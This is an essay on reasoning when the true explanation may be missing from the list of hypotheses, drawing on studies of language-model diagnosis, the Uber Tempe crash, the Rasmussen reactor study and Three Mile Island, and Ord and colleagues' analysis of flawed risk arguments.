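A kitchen scale fits this description. Experiment A is weighing a bag of flour, and experiment B is reading the empty scale. The cook assumes the empty scale reads zero on average, but it reads 20 grams. The cook's hypotheses are the possible weights of the flour, and each one includes the mistake about the scale.

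Suppose the cook always picks the experiment that should reveal most about the flour. The expected gain in information from one more weighing is

gain = ½ ln(1 + v/σ²),

where v is the variance of the cook's current estimate and σ² is the variance of a single reading. More weighings make v smaller but never zero, so the gain is always positive. The expected gain from reading the empty scale is exactly zero, because the cook thinks that reading has nothing to do with the flour. The cook will therefore never look at the empty scale.

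If the flour weighs 500 grams and single readings have a standard deviation of 10 grams, 100 weighings will give an estimate near 520 grams with a standard error of 1 gram. The true weight is then 20 standard errors from the estimate, though no reading has looked odd. In the coin example for Berk's theorem, the tosses showed that both hypotheses fitted badly, but the cook's method of choosing experiments prevents the readings from revealing a bad fit.

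### A test that can reject every hypothesis

Since Bayes' rule can't reject every hypothesis in a set, Ma and colleagues add a separate test of the whole model class, meaning one set of equations with every possible value of its unknown numbers. It works as follows:

1. Before each experiment, the system makes a prediction from outside the current class, for example by adding a mechanism that the class lacks.
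2. After several experiments, it multiplies together the probabilities that these outside predictions gave to the actual results.
3. It finds the single member of the current class that best fits the same results, and calculates how probable that member makes them.
4. It divides the outside figure by the inside one, and rejects the class if the ratio ever reaches 40.

The comparison favors the current class, because the system picks the best member after seeing the results but has to make the outside predictions before seeing them.

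The threshold of 40 limits false alarms. If some member of the class is true, the best-fitting member fits at least as well as the true one, so the ratio is no higher than it would be with the true member in its place. The ratio computed with the true member behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with 1 and can't go into debt, so it has at most a one in 40 chance of ever reaching 40. The system can therefore check the ratio after every experiment and have at most a 2.5% chance of rejecting a class that contains the truth. After a rejection, it revises the class and starts again with a higher threshold, which keeps the total chance of a false rejection below 5%. In simulations, the first test wrongly rejected 2.1% of adequate classes.

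The test would reject both listed hypotheses about the fair coin that landed heads 516 times in 1,000 tosses, because an outside prediction of 50% heads beats the better hypothesis by far more than 40 to one.

The test also avoids the dispute about the catch-all. Nobody has to say how probable the results are under "something else", because the test can reject a class if a single definite prediction beats every member of it, even if that prediction is false. But the test gives no probability for any hypothesis, and it can't reject a class if nobody can think of a better prediction.

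Sometimes only a combination of experiments can reveal the error. Suppose an engineer assumes that a spring is equally stiff under all loads, when it is actually stiffer under heavy ones. Measurements under light loads fit one stiffness and measurements under heavy loads fit another, so the engineer can detect the error only by comparing the two sets. In a similar case that Ma and colleagues calculate, each reading adds an average of 2w(1 − w) to the logarithm of the ratio, where w is the share of readings from one of the two experiments. This average is zero if all the readings come from one experiment and reaches its maximum of 0.5 with an even split. Since the logarithm of 40 is about 3.7, an even split should lead to rejection after seven or eight readings.

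### When the answer is outside the library

Ma and colleagues built a system that chooses a possible change to its equations and an experiment to test it. The changes come from a library of mechanisms, such as outside forces, time delays and responses that level off. They trained the system on 2,000 simulated systems and tested it on 400 others, allowing up to 32 experiments on each. It identified the exact missing mechanism in 89.5% of cases, while a method that chose experiments by how much the candidates' predictions differed did so in 58%. In one case, a straight line fitted all the early data almost perfectly. The system then tried a setting 2.6 times beyond the range of those data, where the response levelled off.

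They also tested 200 systems whose true mechanism was not in the library, so the omission rate was 100%. The right answer was to report that the library was insufficient. The table compares the system with three alternatives. One of these, LLM-ACES, uses a language model to propose equations.

| Method | Rejected the starting class | Reported an insufficient library | Endorsed a false model |
|---|---|---|---|
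| Experiments spread evenly | 69% | 42% | 31% |
| LLM-ACES with an added test | 76% | 51% | 26% |
| Same class test, but changes and experiments chosen separately | 88% | 70% | 14% |
| Ma and colleagues' full system | 92.5% | 88% | 5.5% |

The third method rejected the starting class almost as often as the full system did, but it was more likely to accept a wrong replacement, so an investigator can notice that a theory has failed and still adopt another false one.

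A rough calculation shows how much this kind of detection could help. Suppose the true mechanism is outside the library in 20% of problems. A system that always endorsed some model, and was right in 89.5% of the other problems, would be right 71.6% of the time overall. If it instead endorsed no model in 88% of the out-of-library problems, about 87% of its endorsements would be right.

Open scientific problems offer much less favourable conditions than Ma and colleagues' tests, in which the systems under study obeyed fairly simple equations, the experiments were repeatable, and the program had practised on thousands of problems with known answers. In a real laboratory, a result that no hypothesis explains may come from a faulty instrument, as when passing trains disturbed the accelerator near Geneva. Even in simulation, when the missing mechanism had only weak effects, the test rejected the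 class in 80.5% of cases instead of 93.9%, and took twice as many experiments. In a separate set of simulated physical worlds, the AI system succeeded in 42 of 55 trials, but in only one of five in a world with dark matter and none of five in a world with extra dimensions. It also can't invent a mechanism that its library can't express.

### Seeing the evidence and missing the cause

A complete list of causes doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to find a hidden fault in simulated networks of 20 genes. Either one gene was stuck at high or low activity, or one of three outside signals was permanently on. The prompt named these types of fault, which left at most 43 possibilities. The genes had invented names so that models couldn't rely on memory. An agent could run up to 31 experiments,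 such as blocking a gene and observing the effect on three measured traits. It then had to commit to a diagnosis before trying to restore the traits to their healthy range.

Agents were better at repairing the networks than at explaining them. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all 20 networks of medium difficulty but identified the fault in only 55% of them. An agent can often compensate for a fault by changing a different gene, so a successful repair does not show that the diagnosis is right.

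Over all 420 sessions, accuracy depended strongly on how the agent had tested the true cause:

| Tests of the true cause | Sessions | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 108 | 0% |
| In one direction, such as only lowering a gene's activity | 156 | 4% |
| In both directions | 156 | 71% |

No agent diagnosed a cause it had not tested. But the 108 sessions in which the agent never tested the true cause make up only about 36% of the wrong diagnoses, so in most failures the agent had tested the true cause and still blamed something else. Tests are an imperfect guide to which hypotheses an agent considered, because an agent may test every gene without suspecting any, or suspect a gene and never test it. Suspicion may also explain part of the advantage of testing in both directions, since agents probably test a cause more thoroughly once they suspect it.

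Gogleva and colleagues could simulate every possible experiment, so they knew which results would distinguish the true fault from rivals that initially looked the same. Where such results were available, agents obtained at least one in 91% of sessions, usually with many experiments still to come. They were right in only 30% of those sessions. The 91% figure overstates how often agents had conclusive evidence, because a result counted if it ruled out any one rival, and some networks had several.

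To find out what went wrong, the researchers gave all seven models the same experimental records, with different amounts of help.

| What the model received | Correct answers across the seven models |
|---|---|
| Two possible causes, what each predicts, and one decisive result | 97–100% |
| Two possible causes, what each predicts, and a full record | 88–100% |
| Two possible causes and a full record | 51–74% |
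| A full record only | 37–77% |
| Nothing, so it had to investigate the same networks itself | 9–58% |

In the third row, the true cause is one of only two options, so guessing would be right half the time, yet some models barely did better. They could find the decisive result in a long record and interpret it, but only if someone told them what each cause predicted. In terms of Bayes' theorem, they had the right hypothesis and evidence but couldn't work out the likelihood, so a longer list of hypotheses would not fix the problem.

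When both causes predicted almost the same result, the models answered "undetermined" only 30% to 53% of the time, and otherwise chose one of the two causes.

Agents don't choose their experiments particularly well either. In Gogleva and colleagues' study, 24% of the agents' experiments could distinguish the true fault from a rival, compared with 19% of randomly chosen experiments. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a fixed number of noisy measurements to find the best of many candidates. Three of the models used most of their measurements to re-test candidates they had already measured.

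### Stopping early in medicine and computing

Language models often commit too early on single medical questions. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also stop too early when they have to ask for the evidence. The researchers gave 32 models 20 invented cases of blood cancer, each in three rounds, from the first appointment to the final laboratory results. In each round, a model could request one item at a time, such as a biopsy, before giving a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan.

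The models requested about 57% of the available items in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, which included the genetic results. Models that requested more items tended to score higher. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68% overall. Every model did worse on the list of alternatives than on the diagnosis.

Of the 323 diagnoses that were not fully correct in the first round, 66% were still not fully correct in the last. Braitsch and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, or sticking to a first impression. But the standard was stricter in the last round, when a model had to give a leukaemia's genetic subtype and risk group as well as its name. Half of the diagnoses that were fully correct at first also lost full marks by the end, mostly because they lacked such details. An AI judge read the models' reasoning and most often flagged premature closure, anchoring and stopping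 at the first plausible explanation. However, it flagged errors in only 8.8% of the records, so either it missed many errors or most wrong answers had other causes.

Engineers face a similar task when a fault in one part of a cloud computing system causes alarms elsewhere. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) ran 48,000 such diagnoses with six open-weight models. The prompt listed the possible types of fault, and each model had to name three hypotheses. The best model's three hypotheses included the right location and type of fault 36% of the time on the easier of two systems and 9% of the time on the harder one. Models that investigated step by step with tools often did no better than models that were shown everything at once.

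Another AI judge labelled reasoning errors in about 3,000 of these runs. When a model fixed on one hypothesis early or failed to revise a claim that later evidence contradicted, its diagnosis was correct at least 15 percentage points less often than when it did not. These errors may cause wrong diagnoses, or difficult faults may cause both.

### How many possibilities a model proposes

The fault-finding tasks came with a list of possible causes or fault types, which real investigators often lack. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, tested how well models draw up such a list themselves. They removed the conclusions from 988 documents, including accident reports and research papers, but kept the facts. Fifteen models then proposed hypotheses to investigate, and an AI judge compared their proposals. In accident investigation, computer operations and financial analysis,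 models could propose any number of hypotheses, and the judge also considered how many different directions the hypotheses covered.

Weaker models often proposed only a few familiar explanations when the facts supported more. Zhong and colleagues also observed what they call candidate compression, in which a model finds several plausible explanations during its analysis but leaves some out of its final answer. A researcher who saw only that answer would wrongly conclude that the model had never thought of them. Candidate compression happened particularly when models used structured techniques adapted from intelligence analysis, some of which are meant to widen the search. The techniques improved some models' rankings and lowered others'.

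The judge's ratings don't show how often the models' lists omitted the true cause. On financial cases without the techniques, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 4.55 out of 5 for breadth and Gemini 3 Flash scored 3.78, but a broad list can still lack the true cause. The study also didn't measure the models' confidence in the completeness of their lists.

### Commitment without a stated confidence

The studies of gene networks, blood cancer and cloud faults measured errors but not confidence, and Ma and colleagues' system gives a verdict without a probability. Gogleva and colleagues told their agents to commit "only when confident", but the agents committed in all 420 sessions and were right in about 28% of them. This may not reflect severe overconfidence, because an agent had to commit before it could attempt a repair, so even one with serious doubts had a reason to commit.

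*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) distinguishes an agent's judgement of whether a question can be answered from its decision to answer. When questions had no knowable answer but came with a lot of supposed evidence, two of the models tested committed to an answer every time, while a smaller model from one of the same developers never did. The paper's explanation is that models can often tell that a question is unanswerable but don't use that judgement when deciding whether to answer.

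*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses a more direct method. After every experiment, researchers ask a model how probable each hypothesis is and compare its answers with those from Bayes' rule. This tests how well the model weighs a fixed set of hypotheses. Researchers could adapt the method by secretly leaving the true hypothesis out of the set in some trials and letting the model assign probability to "none of these". This could show whether the model's confidence falls as unexplained results accumulate.

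## Accidents, risk estimates and decisions when the list may be incomplete

An experimenter can hide the right hypothesis from a person or a model and watch what happens. People who build self-driving cars or nuclear reactors list the dangers they can think of, and have to decide whether to go ahead before they know how complete the list is. Sometimes an accident shows that the list was missing a danger or that nobody was using it.

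### A pedestrian outside a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour, with one employee at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct how its software had classified the woman and where it had predicted she would go.

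The software first classified each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier movements and from a "goal" that suited its class. A vehicle's usual goal, for example, was to continue along its lane. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored its earlier movements. Objects in the "other" class had no goal, so the software assumed they would stay where they were.

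| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's path |
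| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, although that class was on its list, so part of the error was choosing wrongly among listed possibilities. But the software also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted such a crossing only from her movements, and only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. Fortune (2019) quotes the board's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

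The catch-all category in Uber's software, "other", did not help. The software predicted that an object in this category would not move, which is a dangerous assumption about an unidentified object beside the car's lane. Philosophers have a different complaint about catch-alls, that they make no definite prediction. A catch-all protects people only if the system becomes more careful when it chooses that category.

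The car still had room to stop when the software predicted that a bicycle would travel along the next lane. The car was about 48 metres from the point of impact, and the NTSB's figures imply that it needed about 42 metres to stop from that speed within the software's normal limits on braking.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently. By the end of the delay, the car could no longer avoid the collision, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. With 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

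Uber's staff knew about jaywalkers, but the software's list of possible goals did not include jaywalking. The company trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they had encountered them while testing. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. After the crash, Uber added midblock crossing as a possible goal and made the software keep an object's movement history when the object's classification changed. In the company's simulation of the crash, a newer version of the software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This result is weak evidence about other missing possibilities, because Uber already knew what had gone wrong in this crash.

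### A study that had listed the accident

For the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), a team under the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen spent three years working out how the core of an American reactor could melt. They used fault trees, like the one psychologists later gave to students and mechanics, and event trees, which start from a first failure and trace what follows if each safety system works or fails. After screening thousands of possible accidents, they put the probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. They thought their probabilities could be wrong by a factor of 5 in either direction, which gives a range from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000.

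Experience could not confirm such a low figure. Reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt. Even if the true risk had been one in 100 per reactor-year, there would have been a 13% chance of no melts in that time.

Rasmussen's team admitted they could not prove their list was complete, but thought it unlikely that they had overlooked an accident that would significantly change the total risk. They argued that a large release of radioactivity requires melted fuel, and that they understood the physical processes that can melt it. This argument is stronger than saying they had searched hard, because any unlisted accident would still have to overheat the fuel. But it doesn't limit the number of ways the fuel could overheat, or their total probability.

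After heavy criticism of the study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but found the error margins "greatly understated". They were sure that a factor of 5 was too small but could not say what the right factor was. They also could not tell whether the estimated risks were too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had ignored operators' ability to improvise, which made the estimates too high. But it may also have underestimated common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safety systems at once, which would make the estimates too low.

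They also considered what the study might have left out. They wrote that nobody can produce an event tree that is complete in the mathematical sense, so the test is whether engineers can show that the omissions are small. They called an omission significant if it would at least double the overall risk. Nobody had found one since 1975, although some members had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". Some thought that unknown accidents might multiply the risk by a small factor, but not by ten. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could be so confident about a system as complex as a nuclear plant. None of them had a record of how often such lists are incomplete, so they were estimating the risk from unlisted accidents by judgement.

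The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, was more optimistic. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study most likely overstated the risk, and that if it understated the risk, it did so by a factor of less than four. The NRC nevertheless accepted the Lewis Committee's review and withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

According to the NRC's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study*, this kind of risk assessment was then "dead" for two months. On 28 March 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened to relieve pressure and failed to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve was shut. They thought the system was overfilling, so they cut the emergency supply from 1,000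 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was left without water, which severely damaged it.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that Rasmussen's team had already listed and analysed accidents of this kind. The team had shown that small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe breaks on which the NRC concentrated, and could be just as harmful. The commission concluded that an accident like this "should have been expected" in the 400 or more reactor-years that American plants had operated by then.

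This doesn't confirm the estimate of one in 20,000. At that rate, the chance of a core melt in 400 reactor-years is only 2%. At the top of the study's range, one in 4,000, it is about 10%. The commission's conclusion makes sense for the broader class of small leaks, but not for core melts. The study was right about which accidents to worry about, but that doesn't show its probabilities were calibrated.

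The operators at Three Mile Island did not consider that a valve had stuck open, a possibility that people elsewhere already knew about. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and operators there had also wrongly interfered with the emergency water. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned that the same event at full power could well have damaged the fuel. Neither the company nor the NRC told other plants what operators should do if it happened again.

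### What accident reports can show

Investigators write long reports about accidents, but seldom about days when an incomplete list did no harm. Accident reports therefore have the same selection problem as Stanford's cases of abandoned theories. To estimate an omission rate from Uber's test drives, a researcher would need to know how often a car encountered something its software could not predict, including the times when the operator took over or the object moved out of the way.

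In both cases, somebody knew about the missing danger. Uber's trainers knew about jaywalkers, and several engineers had warned about operators and stuck valves. But these cases are weak evidence that somebody always knows, because investigators look for the warnings that came true. If a hundred engineers each write a memo about a different accident and one of the accidents happens, one engineer will look prophetic, and nobody will count the other 99 memos. Investigators would also find no memo about an accident that no one had imagined.

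Accident reports are better evidence of how a possibility gets lost. It may be missing from the list, as it was from the software's list of goals. It may be on a list that never reaches the people who need it. Or a system may have a category for the unknown but treat it as harmless. These failures need different remedies, and a longer list would fix only the first.

We can't learn much about calibration from either accident. The NTSB published the software's classifications but not the probabilities the software assigned to them, and nobody recorded how sure the operators at Three Mile Island were that the valve was shut. Rasmussen's team gave a probability of one in 20,000, but one accident isn't enough to test it.

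### When the argument behind an estimate may be wrong

If an expert calculates that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion, that figure holds only if the calculation and everything behind it are sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The probability of the catastrophe is then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

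The expert has estimated only P(X | A), the risk if the argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be one in 10,000 if it were. A sound argument contributes about one in a billion to the total. A flawed argument contributes 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million, which is 100 times as much. The total is therefore about one in ten million, and if the catastrophe did happen, there would be about a 99% chance that the argument was flawed.

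In Ord and colleagues' example, the risk if the argument is flawed is one in 1,000, and the total risk is just over one in a million. If the risk under a flawed argument were only one in a million, the total would be about one in 500 million, only twice the expert's figure.

Making the expert's figure even smaller hardly lowers the overall risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva. If there were a one in 1,000 chance that the argument for this figure was flawed, and a one in 10,000 risk of disaster if it was, the overall risk would still be one in ten million.

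The correction matters much less for larger risks. If an expert estimates a risk of 10%, allowing for a small chance of error might change the total to 10.001%. Ord and colleagues therefore apply their argument to risks that are both very improbable and very serious.

To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues start with retractions of medical papers. About six in 100,000 papers were retracted, but by one statistical model's estimate, the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat such a figure as a minimum, because many papers with serious errors are never retracted. Retractions are at best a rough guide to flaws in safety analyses, which may get more checking than ordinary papers.

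They also divide arguments into three parts, each of which can fail: the general theory, the model of the particular case, and the calculations. A calculation mistake caused NASA to lose a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when a contractor's software used imperial units and NASA's used metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out how one form of lithium would react. The designers understood the theory, so they could have included this reaction.

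Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was a failure of theory. Kelvin calculated an age of 20 to 40 million years from the planet's temperature and the way it conducts heat. His calculation left out the heat from radioactivity, which nobody had discovered yet, so checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the error. Failures of theory are the hardest of the three kinds of mistake to put a probability on, for the reasons that Salmon and others gave in the dispute over the catch-all.

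A further example is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a US accelerator. Physicists had estimated that its risk of creating "strange matter" that could destroy the Earth was below two in a billion per year of operation, partly because natural collisions in space had not destroyed the stars. Five years after the machine started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument. People can observe only a history in which their own planet survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected limit was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. So finding a flaw in an argument doesn't always mean that the danger was greater than people thought, although nobody could have known that in this case before making the correction.

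Independent arguments can reduce the chance that all of them are wrong. The main safety analysis for the LHC has three arguments that any black holes it made would be harmless. The first is that they should decay quickly. The second is that if they don't, they should keep an electric charge, which would also make naturally produced black holes stop inside the Earth, and the Earth has survived those. The third, in case both of these fail, is that the age of certain dense stars limits how fast a black hole could grow. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. But the arguments may share an unknown mistake, just as any other estimate based on the Earth's cooling would have left out the same heat as Kelvin's. A one in 10,000 chance of a shared mistake would be 100 times as large as the chance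 that both arguments fail because of separate mistakes.

### If the numbers are guesses

Nobody knows the chance that an argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues agree that the risk if it is flawed is even harder to estimate. But using the expert's figure unchanged also requires a guess about that risk. Anyone who thinks the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and still believes the total risk is close to the expert's one in a billion, must think the risk under a flawed argument is well below one in a million, which may be true but needs a justification.

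*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that people who manage risks always have to work with rough probabilities. Engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, had no large statistical trials to rely on. When a choice is unavoidable, doing nothing is one of the options, and choosing it also depends on a judgement about the risks. This is a good reply to someone who wants to ignore the problem. But it doesn't make the probabilities accurate, so a decision that would change if one of them were ten times higher or lower is still unreliable.

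Ord and colleagues also apply their argument to itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should accept the expert's estimate of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that their revised estimate of one in a million is right. The weighted average is still about one in ten million, 100 times the expert's estimate.

The formula could seem to prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of a way for the pencil to do that, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the two possibilities cancel out. This argument works for pencils, but it is less clear that it works for a new technology, where people can often describe a danger vaguely without knowing whether it is real.

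*Big Bang, Low Bar* considers a similar worry about advanced AI, that someone could block any project by claiming it could cause a big enough disaster, and replies that the probabilities people have claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny. If so, the formula matters less for those estimates than for a claim that a particular system is very safe. Suppose a developer argues that a system has a one in a million chance of causing serious harm. If there is a 5% chance that the argument leaves out an important way the system could fail, and a 1% chance of harm in that case, the total risk is about one in 2,000. More tests of the failures already on the developer's list would barely reduce that total.

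### Choosing when something may be missing

Suppose the manager of a chemical plant gets a strange temperature reading and thinks there is an 80% chance that a sensor is faulty and a 20% chance that a pump is worn. The plant can keep running, slow down for an inspection, or shut down. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, and the last two columns give the average payoff without a catch-all for unlisted causes and with 5% probability reserved for one.

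| Action | Faulty sensor | Worn pump | Unlisted cause | Average, no reserve | Average, 5% reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 100 | 40 | −2,000 | 88 | −16.4 |
| Slow down and inspect | 70 | 60 | −100 | 68 | 59.6 |
| Shut down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best choice is to keep running if the manager holds nothing in reserve, but a 5% reserve changes it to slowing down, even though the manager has no idea what the unlisted cause might be. Any reserve above about 1% leads to the same choice, so the manager doesn't need to know whether 5% is exactly right.

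The manager needs some idea of how bad an unlisted cause could be. If keeping the plant running with such a cause present would cost 400 instead of 2,000, a 5% reserve would not change the choice. People can sometimes put an upper limit on the damage without listing the causes. The manager might know that the plant is worth two million dollars, for instance, just as Rasmussen's team knew that a large release of radioactivity required melted fuel. In other cases they can't. Early industrialists, for example, could not have estimated the cost of a greenhouse effect.

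A fixed reserve also wastes money when the list is more complete than the manager thinks. If unlisted causes account for only one strange reading in 200, slowing down every time costs about $10,000 more per reading than keeping the plant running. Varying the reserve from case to case would be cheaper. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that people can apparently learn to recognise when a possibility is likely to be missing, even though they can't control which possibilities come to mind.

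**Ranges of probability.** A manager who doubts the 5% figure could use a range instead, such as 0 to 10%. The average payoff then lies between 88 and −121 for keeping the plant running, and between 68 and 51 for slowing it down. A cautious rule is to choose the action with the highest minimum payoff, which here is slowing down. If the top of the range is above about 40%, the same rule favours shutting down, so a manager who has no idea of the probability and uses 0 to 100% would shut the plant after every strange reading. A more relaxed rule allows any action that is best somewhere in the range. With a range of 0 to 10%, it allows both running and slowing down, so the manager still has to choose between them.

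**Reversible actions.** Slowing down is attractive partly because the manager can speed up again tomorrow, and somebody may think of the missing cause in the meantime. If the list turns out to be complete, slowing down costs an average of $20,000 per reading. People also judge whether an action is reversible by the effects they know about. A nineteenth-century factory owner could have closed the factory at any time, but that would not have removed the carbon dioxide it had already put in the air. Delay can also have irreversible effects. The operators at Three Mile Island could have turned the water back up at any time, but the core was already being damaged while they worked out what was wrong.

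**Triggers for surprise.** The manager could decide in advance to shut the plant if a reading is too high for either a faulty sensor or a worn pump to explain. Uber could have made its car slow down whenever an object's class kept changing, which would have given it several seconds' warning in Tempe. But such triggers also cause false alarms. If an unlisted cause is behind ten of 10,000 readings, and the trigger catches nine of them but also goes off for 5% of the rest, there will be about 500 false alarms for nine real ones. People soon learn to ignore such an alarm or, as Uber did, to delay the response. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident at Three Mile Island, with no way to silence the unimportant ones. After the Tempe crash, Uber removed its one-second delay and reported no increase in false emergencies, but by then its cars were driving no faster than 25 miles per hour.

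A trigger also can't detect a false explanation that fits the readings well. For example, the light in the control room seemed to show that the valve was closed.

**Deferring to someone with a different list.** The manager could call a specialist and keep the plant running unless the specialist finds an unlisted cause, in which case the manager shuts it down. With 5% reserved for unlisted causes, a specialist who always recognises them raises the average payoff to 83.6, compared with 59.6 for slowing down, so each call is worth up to $24,000. If the specialist misses half of them, the average falls to 33.6, and the manager would do better to slow down without calling. The specialist has to catch at least 76% of unlisted causes for calling to match slowing down, even if the call is free. A specialist who trained at the same plant and has the same list would catch none.

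Most calls would also be unnecessary, because the manager's own list is complete 95% of the time. Similarly, some language models withhold right answers as well as wrong ones when a prompt urges them to abstain. The other person also has to be paying attention and have time to act. Uber's software relied on an operator whose training had covered jaywalkers, but it alerted her only a fifth of a second before the car hit a jaywalker.
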